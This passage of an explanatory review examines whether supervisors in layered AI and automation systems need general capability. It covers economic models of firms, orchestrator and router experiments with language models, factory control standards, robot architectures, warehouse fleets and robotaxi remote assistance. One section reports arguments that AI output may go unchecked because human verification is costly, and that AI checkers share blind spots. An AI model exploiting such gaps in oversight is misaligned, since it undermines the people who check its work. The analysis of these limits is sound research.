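Farach applies the floor only to consequential decisions that a firm cannot cheaply explore before committing. If the firm can try several options in parallel and keep the best, computing power can replace the manager's judgement. For example, software can test ten robot schedules in a simulator before it uses one, but loading a truck with the wrong boxes can be expensive to undo. The framework by Tomašev and colleagues makes a similar distinction between reversible and irreversible steps.

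The size of the floor is an assumption, and Farach says that nobody has measured it. He cites a benchmark by Pan and colleagues in which AI models chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but only 21.0% when substantial later work was needed to produce it. These scores suggest that some choices remain difficult for AI, but Farach warns that they don't measure how much of a manager's time such choices take. He also cites Ewens and Giroud's study of more than 3,100 US public firms, which found that firms reduced their layers of management after adopting AI. That finding is consistent with wider spans, whether or not there is a floor.

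In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe work in which people decide what they want, machines carry it out, and people check the results and take responsibility for them. They expect the cost of automating work to fall with the price of computing, while the cost of checking it stays tied to human time. This would widen the gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check. Some work will be cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and firms will be tempted to use it unchecked because they keep the gains while others bear much of the risk.

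This result also assumes that the firm can't have a second AI do the checking. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI checkers share blind spots with the systems they check. In the earlier cost example, the general system caught all 100 failures, but if it missed the same 20 as the narrow checker, the firm would pay $150 instead of $51 and catch no more failures. However, shared blind spots are an argument only against checkers that resemble the system they check. A scale that weighs every packed box is about as narrow as a checker can be, and it is unlikely to repeat a language model's mistakes.

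Catalini and colleagues don't think the human position is stable either. Junior employees learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it, so automating their jobs reduces the supply of future checkers. Experts also turn their own knowledge into training data for systems that may replace them. Bainbridge described how an operator loses skills while watching a machine, and here a whole profession may lose them over a generation. A firm with good reasons to keep people at the top can still find that fewer people are able to do the job each year.

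### Coordination as a separate skill

None of these models has a supervisor that is bad at everything except supervising. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, include one. Their example has coders who score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, writers with the opposite scores, and coordinators who score 1 for both. Each worker also has a score for coordination, which is 0.75 for coders and writers and 0.97 for coordinators. A firm's task skills determine how productive it is at a given size, and its average coordination score determines how large it can usefully grow. The best size is

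m = 1.75 / (1 − a) − 1

where a is the average coordination score. Six coders and six writers do best in two firms of six, which produce 165.3 units in total. Adding a coordinator to each firm raises the best size to seven and total output to 182.0. The coordinators earn 2.41 each, although they would earn only 0.70 working alone.

In this example, a supervisor can be valuable without much skill at any of the tasks below it. That supports a narrow coordinator up to a point, though the coders and writers still earn more than the coordinators, at 4.15 each. When AI surpasses people at both tasks without coordinating any better, coordinators earn more than specialists in the illustrated case, 0.48 against 0.39, because better workers make good coordination more valuable.

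The best firm size rises quickly as coordination improves, from 34 when the average score is 0.95 to 174 when it is 0.99. When the score is above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one, so in a large enough market one giant firm of AI copies takes over, even if the copies are only moderately good at their tasks. Some human coordinators lose their jobs, while specialists can still find work in smaller markets. Imas and colleagues suggest that copies of one model might coordinate unusually well because they can share complete records and pursue the same objective. Such copies would have little need for a translator, but Imas and colleagues also note that groups of AI agents currently coordinate poorly.

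The conclusion depends on treating coordination as a separate skill that can improve while task skills stay the same. Drexler and Ngo disagree about whether a real system could coordinate programmers, chemists and robots without knowing much about their work. Imas and colleagues assume that it could. They also leave the internal structure of firms unspecified. Their giant AI firm could have a general supervisor at the top, a narrow scheduler or thousands of equal copies with no supervisor, and the model would predict the same output for a given mix of capabilities.

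## Experiments that vary the supervisor

Imas and colleagues assume that a supervisor can be good at coordination and poor at everything else. AI researchers can test something close to this by replacing the supervising model and leaving the systems below it unchanged. They usually give a model's size in billions of parameters, so an 8B model has 8 billion.

### Strong planners with weak workers

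In *OptAgent*, Jiang, Xu and Dong (2026) built a system that answers questions about running a building, such as how a larger battery would change its energy costs. An orchestrator writes a plan and assigns the steps to 11 specialist agents, which have 72 software tools between them for jobs like changing a heating system's settings or running a simulation. The specialists are language models, but the simulator beneath them is not, so the system resembles layered automation more closely than most.

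Jiang and colleagues tested five language models, from a 1.7B-parameter model to the commercial GPT-4o mini, in all 25 pairings of orchestrator and specialists. They ran each pairing on 53 requests in three planning modes, for a total of 3,975 runs. The choice of orchestrator mattered far more than the choice of specialists. With GPT-4o mini as the orchestrator, accuracy could exceed 90% even in the planning mode that worked worst overall. Better specialists helped little when the orchestrator was weak, because a specialist given the wrong job cannot fix the plan. Half of all runs scored above 70%, 46% scored below 30%, and few fell in between.

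The design probably exaggerates the orchestrator's importance. In two of the three modes, the orchestrator picks the tools and fills in their inputs itself, so the specialists have few decisions left to make. The scores also measure how closely each run matches an expected list of agents, tools, steps and inputs, not whether the final advice about the building was good. A specialist that found a better route would lose marks.

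Larger models were not always more reliable. Runs with the 4B model failed completely 49.3% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the 1.7B model, and the 30B model did slightly worse than the 9B model in several pairings. Jiang and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models try to improve on instructions but fail, while the smallest ones follow them. They also note that the 30B model sometimes timed out on their computers and belongs to a different family from the 9B model.

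The planning procedure also made a large difference. The system used 22% of the expected tools on average when the orchestrator received full descriptions of every tool at once. With the same models, this rose to 69% when the orchestrator first picked tools by name and then read only the descriptions of those tools.

Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, varied size and reasoning separately. Their orchestrator directs three sub-agents, which search the web, run code and read files. All the models come from one family, Qwen3, and each can run with or without "thinking", in which it writes out its reasoning before it acts. One of their tests was GAIA, a set of questions that usually require tools. On its 165 questions, an 8B orchestrator with sub-agents of different sizes scored as follows:

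| Sub-agents | Orchestrator without thinking | Orchestrator with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 7.9% | 23.0% |
| 8B | 12.7% | 23.0% |
| 32B | 13.3% | 23.6% |

When the orchestrator had thinking turned on, replacing the 1.7B sub-agents with 32B ones produced only one more correct answer. Thinking helped partly by preventing useless delegation. On a question about what a character says in an online video, the orchestrator without thinking called a nonexistent video tool 15 times, until it ran out of turns. With thinking, it found the line with one web search.

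Żywot and colleagues conclude that performance depends mainly on the orchestrator's capacity. Their results are better evidence that the orchestrator's reasoning matters than that its size does. With 8B sub-agents and thinking switched on for every model, a 32B orchestrator scored slightly lower than an 8B one (21.2% against 24.8%, a difference of six questions).

Delegation added little on GAIA. A single 8B model that used the tools directly, with thinking, scored 21.8%, two questions fewer than the same model with sub-agents. The layered system scored higher on competition mathematics (55% against 40%), but the thinking orchestrator made no tool calls on those problems, so it was solving them itself rather than supervising. Its advantage probably came from the compact record it keeps of its own progress, because without that record its score fell to 36.7%.

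### Small supervisors over larger models

*Team of Thoughts* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models as orchestrators on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Each orchestrator combined answers from a pool of other models with its own reasoning. To keep costs equal, the study converted a budget of 3 cents or 2 cents into a limit on how much each model could write, so more expensive models had lower limits.

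| Model | Score working alone | As orchestrator, 3 cents | As orchestrator, 2 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 95% | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| GPT-5 mini | 89% | 13 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 13 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 13 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 75% | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 93% | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Phi-4 | 13% | 5 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

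The 235B model was much better than the 20B model at solving the problems but much worse at orchestrating. However, the sample was small, probably 15 problems. Wong and colleagues publish percentages without counts, but every orchestrator percentage is a multiple of one fifteenth, and they describe using half of a 30-problem exam for this kind of calibration.

Because the models had budgets, the test measures price and wordiness as well as skill at supervising. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved six fewer problems when its budget fell by one cent, which suggests that some models ran out of money before they had finished. In a similar test on short programming problems, the 235B model scored 78.4% and the 20B model scored 75.7%. If there were 37 problems, as those percentages suggest, the difference was one problem. A larger model is therefore not necessarily the better orchestrator on a small budget,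 but the ranking of these two models could easily change in a larger test.

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that small models can supervise. Su and colleagues trained an 8B supervisor that can call a search engine, a code interpreter, models specialised in mathematics or programming, and large general models, including GPT-5. During training, a failed attempt received no reward, while a successful one received more if it was cheap and fast and used the tools the user preferred. The available tools and their prices changed from one example to the next so that the model could not memorise which tool to call.

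This system scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5, and was 2.5 times as efficient. On a test of calling software functions, the 8B model used GPT-5 in about 40% of steps and did better than an agent that used it for every step.

Models without this training delegated oddly. GPT-5 sent most of its work to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while an ordinary 8B model relied heavily on GPT-5 regardless of cost. Developers can therefore train a model to delegate better without making it larger, much as Imas and colleagues assume.

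The 8B supervisor's success shows that a large general model does not have to be in charge. It does not show that the whole system can do without one, because the supervisor could still hand the hardest parts to GPT-5. In Garicano's model, whoever knows the most holds the top position, but a firm that builds AI systems can give that position to a less knowledgeable model.

*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) describes an even smaller supervisor, with 7B parameters. The Conductor was trained with reinforcement learning to divide problems, write instructions for other models and decide how those models should communicate. The paper reports that the Conductor achieved state-of-the-art results on difficult benchmarks and outperformed hand-designed workflows.

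### Choosing a worker and planning the work

The company Sakana AI later built a product on this research, and its *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions. In the engineer's terms, Fugu is a router, which only chooses which model should handle a request, and Fugu-Ultra is an orchestrator, which plans a sequence of steps for several models.

Fugu works as follows:

1. A language model processes the request, which produces a list of numbers inside the network, called a hidden state.
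2. A small added component, the selection head, turns those numbers into a score for each available worker.
3. Software uses the scores to select a worker and sends it the request. Fugu's own language model never writes any text, which saves a lot of time.

In a long task, Fugu repeats these steps at every turn, so one worker might write a program and another might debug it. The calculation resembles that of a mixture-of-experts gate, but the experts are complete models from different companies.

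To train the selection head, Sakana ran every worker several times on each practice problem and averaged its results. It then turned the averages into target probabilities. If r̄ⱼ is the average result of worker j, its target is

pⱼ = exp(r̄ⱼ / τ) / Σ exp(r̄ₖ / τ)

where the sum runs over all the workers. A smaller τ makes the target favour the best worker more strongly. Suppose three workers solve a problem 90%, 60% and 30% of the time. With τ = 0.3, their targets are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These graded targets tell the head when two workers are almost equally good, which a single "correct" choice would not. Sakana then refined the head on complete programming tasks by trying many small random changes to its parameters and combining the ones that worked best.

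Fugu-Ultra uses the Conductor's method. It writes a plan of up to five steps, and each step gives an instruction, the worker that will carry it out and a list of earlier results the worker may see. In training, a plan scored 0 if software couldn't read it, 0.5 if it ran but gave a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer was right.

Both versions direct the same leading models, so Sakana's results allow a rough comparison between choosing and planning. The last column gives the best score that Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 achieved alone.

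| Test | Fugu (chooses) | Fugu-Ultra (plans) | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 59.0 | 73.7 | 69.2 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1, tasks on a command line | 80.2 | 82.1 | 78.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 47.2 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 60.1 | 58.7 | 58.9 |
| MRCRv2, finding details in long texts | 86.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 |

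Planning did better than choosing on seven of Sakana's 11 tests, tied on one and did worse on three. Choosing alone beat the best single model on seven tests. A fairly simple choice, repeated where necessary, can therefore provide much of the benefit of having several models.

The biggest gap is in software engineering, where planning led by 14.7 points. Most of that gap reflects poor routing by Fugu, because sending every task to Claude Opus 4.8 would have scored 69.2, which is 4.5 points below planning.

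These are the company's own figures, and most of the scores for single models come from the developers of those models, who may have tested them differently. Fugu-Ultra also makes more calls and can draw on a larger pool of workers, so planning isn't the only difference between the two versions. On one longer task, Fugu-Ultra and three single models each ran 123 experiments in a row to improve the training of a small language model. Over three attempts, Fugu-Ultra had an average error of 0.9774, compared with 0.9781 for the best single model. That gain is too small to be clear, because the results varied by more than that between attempts.

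### Teams without a coordinator

The comparisons so far all put a model in charge. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested whether a team of language models needs a supervisor, using more than 20,000 task runs. In the centralised arrangement, one agent analyses the task and assigns roles to the others, who then work in parallel. In the sequential arrangement, the agents take turns in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of those before it, then chooses its own role or opts out of the task.

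The sequential teams did better than teams under a coordinator with all three models she compared. The tasks had several phases and came from several fields. One example was planning a company's move to a new security system. Another language model graded the results on a scale from 0.25 to 1. With 16 agents, sequential teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.875, compared with 0.767 under a coordinator. The scores were 0.829 and 0.738 for DeepSeek v3.2, and 0.800 and 0.713 for GLM-5.

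In a smaller trial with eight agents, teams with complete freedom, whose members all chose their roles at the same time, scored only 0.503 because the agents duplicated one another's work. Sequential teams scored 0.724 and coordinated teams scored 0.640.

The coordinator in this experiment had two serious handicaps. It was the same model as its workers, so it had no knowledge that they lacked, and in Garicano's model such a manager would not be worth having. It also planned only once, and the agents then worked without seeing one another's results. The sequential agents could see all the work finished so far, so their advantage may have come from this information and not from working without a coordinator. They are also slower, since the sixteenth agent has to wait for the other fifteen.

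The sequential team still had a minimal supervisor, since something has to enforce the order of turns and pass the finished work along. A short program can do both, so Dochkina's result is some evidence that a very narrow coordinator can be enough, provided that the workers are general. A warehouse could not copy the arrangement with its existing systems, because a routing program can't read a half-finished recall plan and work out that it should clear shelf 52 and leave the customer letters to another worker.

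Dochkina also concludes from a separate comparison of teams of eight that self-organisation helps strong models and harms weak ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when the agents chose their roles freely and 0.574 with fixed roles, while GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones. But GLM-5 is also one of the three models that did about 12% better in sequential teams than under a coordinator, so it counts as strong in that comparison and weak in this one. Both comparisons used synthetic tasks. The conclusion is plausible, but it needs evidence from more than one weak model.

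*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) makes a more controlled comparison between a single agent and four kinds of team: agents that work independently, agents that talk to one another as peers, agents under an orchestrator, and a mixture of the last two. The 260 configurations covered six benchmarks and three model families, and all had the same prompts, tools and total computation.

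The effect of a supervisor depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which separates easily into parts, orchestrated teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent, a relative gain that would raise a score of 30% to about 54%. On web browsing, teams of peers scored 9.2% higher. But on a planning game in which each step limits the next, every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

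Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to splitting up information that a single agent would hold in its own record. Agents have to compress what they know into messages, which lose detail, and writing those messages uses computation that could have gone into the task. This explanation is close to Ngo's objection that many complex tasks do not split easily. His objection holds for the planning game but not for the financial analysis, so the kind of task a firm has matters a great deal.

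Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve over 45% of a benchmark. If that threshold held generally, better models would gradually remove the need for layers. Sakana's figures suggest that it doesn't hold everywhere. On a newer version of Terminal Bench, one of the benchmarks Kim and colleagues used, single models scored between 70% and 78%, and Fugu-Ultra still improved on them. The two results are compatible because Sakana did not hold computation equal. Extra agents can be worth having if a firm is willing to pay for them, even when they would be a poor use of a fixed budget.

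The strongest argument for a supervisor in this experiment is that teams with an orchestrator amplified errors in individual steps 4.4 times, by Kim and colleagues' measure, compared with 17.2 times for independent agents, because the orchestrator caught some errors before combining the results. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, but it identified the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations they had held back for testing.

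### What each function seems to need

These results look less contradictory if we consider each of a supervisor's functions separately. Choosing a worker seems to need the least capability. Fugu does it with a small selection head, and sometimes the choice barely matters. On short programming problems, Wong and colleagues' orchestrator scored 82.4% alone, 84.4% with workers that software picked at random, and 85.9% when the orchestrator chose them from profiles of their strengths. Adding randomly picked workers therefore produced more than half of the gain.

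That result depends on the workers all being able to attempt the same problems. In a warehouse, a forecasting program cannot do a routing program's job even badly, so choosing the wrong program would fail completely, but the right one is also much easier to identify.

Planning benefits more from a capable supervisor. In both *OptAgent* and Żywot and colleagues' experiment, the quality of the plan mattered more than the workers who carried it out. Reasoning before acting and leaving out irrelevant tool descriptions each helped more than additional parameters. Dochkina's sequential teams managed without an overall plan by spreading the planning among the workers, so each agent had to work out what the task required next.

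Like a manager, a system that combines results can handle only so many at once. Wong and colleagues' system solved 82.8% of the programming problems at the first attempt when it combined answers from two models at a time, but only 60.3% when it combined answers from eight. On a mathematics exam, the score fell from 95.3% to 78.7% when the workers sent their full reasoning along with their answers. A supervisor may therefore do better with a few short reports than with many detailed ones, although a short report can leave out an important detail.

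Checking is harder to replace. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) proves that picking the best of several answers can't raise quality above what the best worker could reach. A supervisor can still beat every individual worker overall by picking different workers for different tasks, but only if it recognises the good answers. On another programming test, Wong and colleagues calculate that a perfect picker would have solved 90.5% of the problems. Their system solved 77.9%, only slightly more than the 76.5% its best member solved alone.

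A supervisor that can't recognise a good answer can take a vote, which requires no understanding of the task. A program that counts identical answers can do this, and it is about as narrow as a supervisor can be. Wong and colleagues found that a majority vote scored 93.3% on the 2024 mathematics exam, while their full system scored 96.0%. A language model that combines answers badly can be worse than no language model. Under the tight budgets of the orchestrator test, Phi-4 received answers from every worker but got only 5 of 15 problems right.

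However, voting requires correct answers to match, as numbers do. Correct programs may have hardly a line in common, so Wong and colleagues did not use voting for code. Voting also fails when most workers make the same mistake. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 agents from one family of models on 55 software repairs. A majority failed on 23 of them, including at least one that no agent got right. Catalini and colleagues raise the same concern about AI checkers, that they share blind spots. A good set of automatic tests would check software better than a vote or a second opinion from a similar model, and the tests would also be narrow tools.

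### Size is not breadth

None of these experiments settles whether the supervisor has to be general-purpose, because nearly every supervisor in them is a general-purpose language model. The supervisors differ in size, reasoning, training and price, but little in the range of tasks they can attempt. A 1.7B model, for example, is worse than a 32B model at most tasks, but it can attempt the same range.

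Su and colleagues' 8B supervisor learned from examples in ten domains and also coped with tools it had not seen in training, which they take as a sign of general reasoning ability. Its success is evidence that a general supervisor can be small and cheap, but it is very little evidence about how a narrow supervisor would perform.

Fugu comes closer to varying breadth, because its selection head can only choose a worker. But the head works from the internal state of a language model already trained on a large amount of text, so it combines wide knowledge with a single job, like Drexler's translation system. Fugu's results support his view that wide knowledge can be enough for a coordinator, at least when it only has to choose workers. Voting and Dochkina's fixed order of turns are much narrower, and both depend on workers that can each attempt the whole task.

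The workers also differ from the specialised systems in a warehouse or laboratory, because most are language models that can read plain-English instructions, ask for clarification and compensate for a vague plan. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* calls adding workers beyond language models, for fields such as biology and robotics, an "exciting, unexplored extension". The building simulator in *OptAgent* is a partial exception, but language models still operate it for the orchestrator.

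An experiment on breadth would keep the lower layer fixed and change the range of tasks that the supervisor can do. The lower layer could be the warehouse's picking controller, routing program and forecaster, running in a simulator. Researchers would then train four supervisors with the same design and the same warehouse records:

| | 1B parameters | 8B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: warehouse messages and records only | Small and narrow | Large and narrow |
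| General: broad text first, then the same warehouse material | Small and general | Large and general |

A fifth supervisor would have the knowledge of the large general model but could produce only requests to the three systems below it, just as Fugu can only name a worker. If it matched the large general model, wide knowledge would be enough without the ability to do other tasks. A conventional program and an experienced warehouse manager would be useful comparisons. Before the main test, the researchers would have to check that the narrow models were narrow by giving all the supervisors unrelated work, such as translation or programming.

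Some test events should be routine, such as a blocked aisle. Others should be new but call for a familiar combination of responses, like the burst pipe. The rest should have no counterpart in the training records, and people who have not seen those records should write these events after training has finished. Each supervisor could stop the warehouse and call the manager at any time, for a fixed penalty. A narrow supervisor would then get credit for stopping safely but be penalised for doing so too often.

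If Ngo is right, the general supervisors' advantage should grow as the events become less familiar, but if Drexler is right, the supervisor with wide knowledge and one job should keep up with them however unfamiliar the events are. If the large narrow model beat the small general one even on new events, size would have mattered more than breadth. The samples would have to be much larger than 15 problems. Researchers would need about 290 events for each supervisor in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 70% at the usual 5% significance level.

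The hardest part would be building a narrow supervisor that can read. Warehouse messages may not contain enough English for a model to learn what a supplier means by "overheat", and adding more text would make the model more general. The researchers could make this part of the experiment by training a series of models on increasing amounts of general text to see how broad a supervisor becomes before it starts to handle the unfamiliar letters well.

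## Evidence from factories, warehouses, vehicles and robots

Factories use narrow supervisors, which those experiments mostly lacked. Engineers put controllers in charge of other controllers decades before language models existed, and each controller could do only one kind of job.

### Five levels of factory control

ISA-95 is a standard for connecting a factory's machines with its business software. It divides the work into five levels, which might look like this in a paint plant:

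| Level | Decision | Time frame | Typical system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Business planning | Make 4,000 litres of white by Friday | Months to shifts | Business planning software |
| 3. Manufacturing operations | Run the batch in tank 7 after the blue batch | Days to seconds | Batch management software |
| 2. Control | Open the steam valve a little further | Under a second | Small industrial computers, operators' screens |
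| 1. Sensing and moving | None (reads the temperature, turns the valve) | – | Thermometers, valves |
| 0. Physical process | None (the paint heats up) | – | The tank |

Automation World's *Identified Information Categories for MOM/ERP + Data Flows* gives the time frame for level 4, and the OPC Foundation's *ISA-95 Summary* gives those for levels 2 and 3.

A level 2 controller can be simple. Suppose it opens the steam valve by 5 percentage points for every degree the tank is below its target. If the target is 80 °C and the thermometer reads 78 °C, it opens the valve by 10 points. It repeats this calculation several times a second and needs no information about paint. Level 3 supplies the target from the batch's recipe, and level 4 supplies the order. Traditionally, each level exchanges data only with the levels next to it.

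Conventional software can perform three of the supervisor's five functions by assigning batches to tanks, monitoring temperatures and combining the results into stock records. Engineers do most of the decomposition in advance, when they write the recipe. Software also handles the exceptions that engineers foresaw, for instance by closing a valve if a tank gets too hot. People handle the rest, and not only at the top level. Control Global's *ISA95 "Levels" for Enterprise Integration* (2008) places the screens that operators use to watch and adjust the process at level 2. An operator can therefore take over a valve while a planner at a higher level changes an order.

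Narrow software can do some of the translating between departments that Crémer, Garicano and Prat assigned to a coordinator. The standards body ISA describes a part of its ISA-95 standard that matches the different names systems use for the same thing. If a tank is "T-07" in the control system and "Mixer 7" in the maintenance system, a table of equivalent names is enough to translate between them.

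Systems at the upper levels of ISA-95 make wider decisions than those at the lower levels, but they are still specialised. A business planning program may affect the whole factory yet be unable to do an unrelated task, such as translating a letter. ISA-95 is good evidence that specialised supervisors can fill most of a hierarchy. However, it is a model of how to divide the work, so it has no data on how often people have to step in.

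### Planners and reflexes in robotics

A factory changes little after its engineers set it up, but a mobile robot's surroundings keep changing. Shakey, a robot that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s, used its sensors to build a model of the room, planned a sequence of actions and then carried them out. Planning was slow, so a plan could be out of date by the time Shakey acted on it.

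Rodney Brooks of MIT proposed removing the planner. In his 1986 subsumption architecture, each layer connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour. The lowest layer avoids obstacles, the next makes the robot wander, and a further layer makes it explore distant places. A higher layer can override a lower one by replacing its signals, but all the layers run at the same time. If someone steps in front of a robot that is heading for a door, the lowest layer turns it aside without input from any other layer. If the exploring layer breaks, the robot still avoids walls.

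The designer split the goals and assigned the jobs by choosing the behaviours and deciding which could override which, so this design has no supervisor to do either. That suits a robot that has to cover a floor without hitting the furniture, but it would be a poor fit for the night-light recall because no layer represents the aim of keeping every light in the building.

Three-layer architectures, which several research groups developed around 1990, kept the reflexes and put the planner back. For a robot that fetches boxes, the layers would work like this:

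1. A planner chooses a route and an order for the boxes, which may take minutes.
2. A sequencer turns the plan into steps such as "go to aisle 4" and "lift the box". If a lift fails, it tries another method from a list.
3. A controller runs the reflexes, such as steering and stopping, many times a second.

The planner has to make a new plan only if the sequencer runs out of methods, so escalation is built into the design. In ATLANTIS, Erann Gat's version, the planner only gave advice, and the sequencer decided whether to use it. The planners of that period were themselves narrow programs. They searched for new plans by combining actions that engineers had described beforehand, and could not use any others.

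### Amazon's warehouse robots

Both designs came from research laboratories, but narrow coordination also works at very large scale. In 2025 Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 sites. A central coordinator issues tasks on each floor, and the models in *DeepFleet* only predict how the robots will move.

Amazon wrote its robots' software but still needs predictions of their traffic. According to Amazon's research site, its planning software already uses all the available computing time, and simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much more. A trained model can estimate the traffic quickly for the planning software, and both are narrow systems.

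Amazon's engineers tested whether the models could predict congestion. They measured the share of travel time that robots lose to one another:

delay = (t_total − t_free) / t_total

Here t_total is the actual travel time, and t_free is the time the same trips would take if robots could pass through each other. A trip that takes 100 seconds but could have taken 80 has a delay of 20%. The best model's error was 3.4% of the true value, so it might estimate a 20% delay as 20.7%. The worst model's error was 187%, so it could estimate the same delay as 57%.

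The effect on deliveries would be better evidence, but there is little information about it. Amazon says that DeepFleet improves the fleet's travel time by 10%, without giving a baseline or a method. The article on its research site calls the same figure a gain in efficiency. It also says that DeepFleet can already help assign tasks, but later describes congestion prediction as the initial use and task assignment as a longer-term goal, so it is unclear how much of the coordinator's work DeepFleet has taken over.

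Simple rules settle some conflicts between robots. In the simulation that goes with the most accurate model, each robot reserves the spaces it is about to cross, and any robot that finds a space taken waits. Breakdowns, however, need people. Amazon says the advanced robotics at its newest type of warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, require 30% more employees in reliability, maintenance and engineering. That figure doesn't separate routine maintenance from emergencies, but it suggests narrow coordination still depends on a lot of human work.

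### Robotaxis that ask for help

Waymo's robotaxis drive themselves and send questions to remote agents when their software is uncertain. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the agents do not watch the cars continuously, and the software can use or reject their answers, much as ATLANTIS could ignore its planner. The agents therefore handle exceptions and perform none of the supervisor's other functions. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that only a response team in the United States, which deals with crashes and safety incidents, can move a stopped vehicle. Tesla gives its remote staff more control, allowing them to drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour.

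In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 human agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. In Garicano's model, a span that wide means workers rarely need help or each question takes very little time. A count of the questions would show which is true of Waymo, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven companies it asked, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often people help their cars.

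Waymo's published figures put an upper limit on how many questions its agents can answer per ride. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes for each of 400,000 weekly rides. If a typical question took 30 seconds, the agents could answer at most 3.5 questions per ride. The real number must be lower, because agents have to be free when a question arrives. The staffing figures are weak evidence of how much the cars can do alone, because they are consistent with both one question per ride and one per hundred rides.

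People also make mistakes in this role. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 occasions when Waymo cars broke the law around school buses. The trade publication School Bus Fleet reports that in one case, which the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, the car sent a remote agent the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered incorrectly, and the car drove past the bus while its stop sign was out.

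The car in this case detected that it needed help, which many automated systems fail to do. Its ability to reject advice was little protection, because it had requested help with a question it could not settle itself. Markey's office suggests the agent may have had an outdated picture or may not have held a US driving licence, but does not establish either. Bainbridge's point that an operator called in suddenly lacks a current view of the process would also apply.

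Several of the companies have a fallback that does not require understanding the situation. If a car cannot reach an agent in time, it is often designed to pull over. This is a form of emergency stop, and it usually works better at the side of a quiet road than in the middle of a junction.

### Language models above robot arms

A robot in a home or a kitchen receives instructions that nobody has broken down into steps beforehand. Developers increasingly handle these instructions with two models, one above the other. The upper one is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and writes text. The lower one is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and a short instruction and moves the robot.

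Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) gives the example of packing a suitcase for London. The upper model reads the travel itinerary and the weather forecast, decides which clothes to take and writes instructions such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The lower model carries them out. The upper model also checks whether each step has succeeded and changes the plan if it hasn't, so it decomposes the task, assigns and monitors the steps, and handles many of the exceptions.

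DeepMind tested the system on eight long tasks with two kinds of robot, then removed or replaced the upper model. The lower model alone got up to 44% of the way through a task, while the full system often got close to 80%. Part of that gap comes from the choice of tasks. Three of the eight, including sorting rubbish, required a web search, which is the upper model's job. The lower model was also smaller and trained mainly to control movement.

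Replacing the upper model is more informative, because both candidates were general-purpose. One was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary general model. The other was Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which DeepMind had trained further to reason about physical space. The share of steps that failed was:

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash on top | Robotics-ER 1.5 on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
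| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Movement | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Movement failures also fell, possibly because the lower model, which was the same in both cases, received clearer instructions. Breadth alone was therefore not enough for a good supervisor, and the better one had also been trained for this job.

A much smaller model can do well with the right training. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the robotics company Physical Intelligence in which both layers start from the same 3B-parameter model. The upper layer chooses a new instruction every second, or immediately if the user speaks. To train it, the researchers divided recordings of people operating the robots into skills lasting a few seconds, such as picking up a piece of lettuce. They then used a large model to generate requests that might have led to each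 skill.

They compared this supervisor with GPT-4o, a far larger general model, and with a human expert who typed the instructions. The robots cleared tables, made sandwiches and collected groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator scored the trials without knowing which method was used. The small model's instructions were on average over 40% more accurate than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o sometimes produced instructions to pick up a new object when the robot's gripper was already full, and once produced an instruction to pick up the "bermuda triangle". The lower model made almost no mistakes when the human expert gave the instructions, so most failures came from poor instructions, as in *OptAgent*.

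GPT-4o had no training on the robot data, only a prompt that listed common skills, while every task came from a domain that the small model had trained on. The comparison is good evidence that a supervisor needs information about what the layer below can do. It doesn't show how the small model would handle something outside those domains, such as a recall notice.

Shi and colleagues also tested a single model without layers, trained on the same invented requests. It often went back to clearing everything from the table when the user had asked it to take only some items. Layers therefore helped even though both layers started from the same model, a result that Ide and Talamàs's model of knowledge would not predict. One likely reason is that the upper layer rereads the user's request every time it chooses an instruction.

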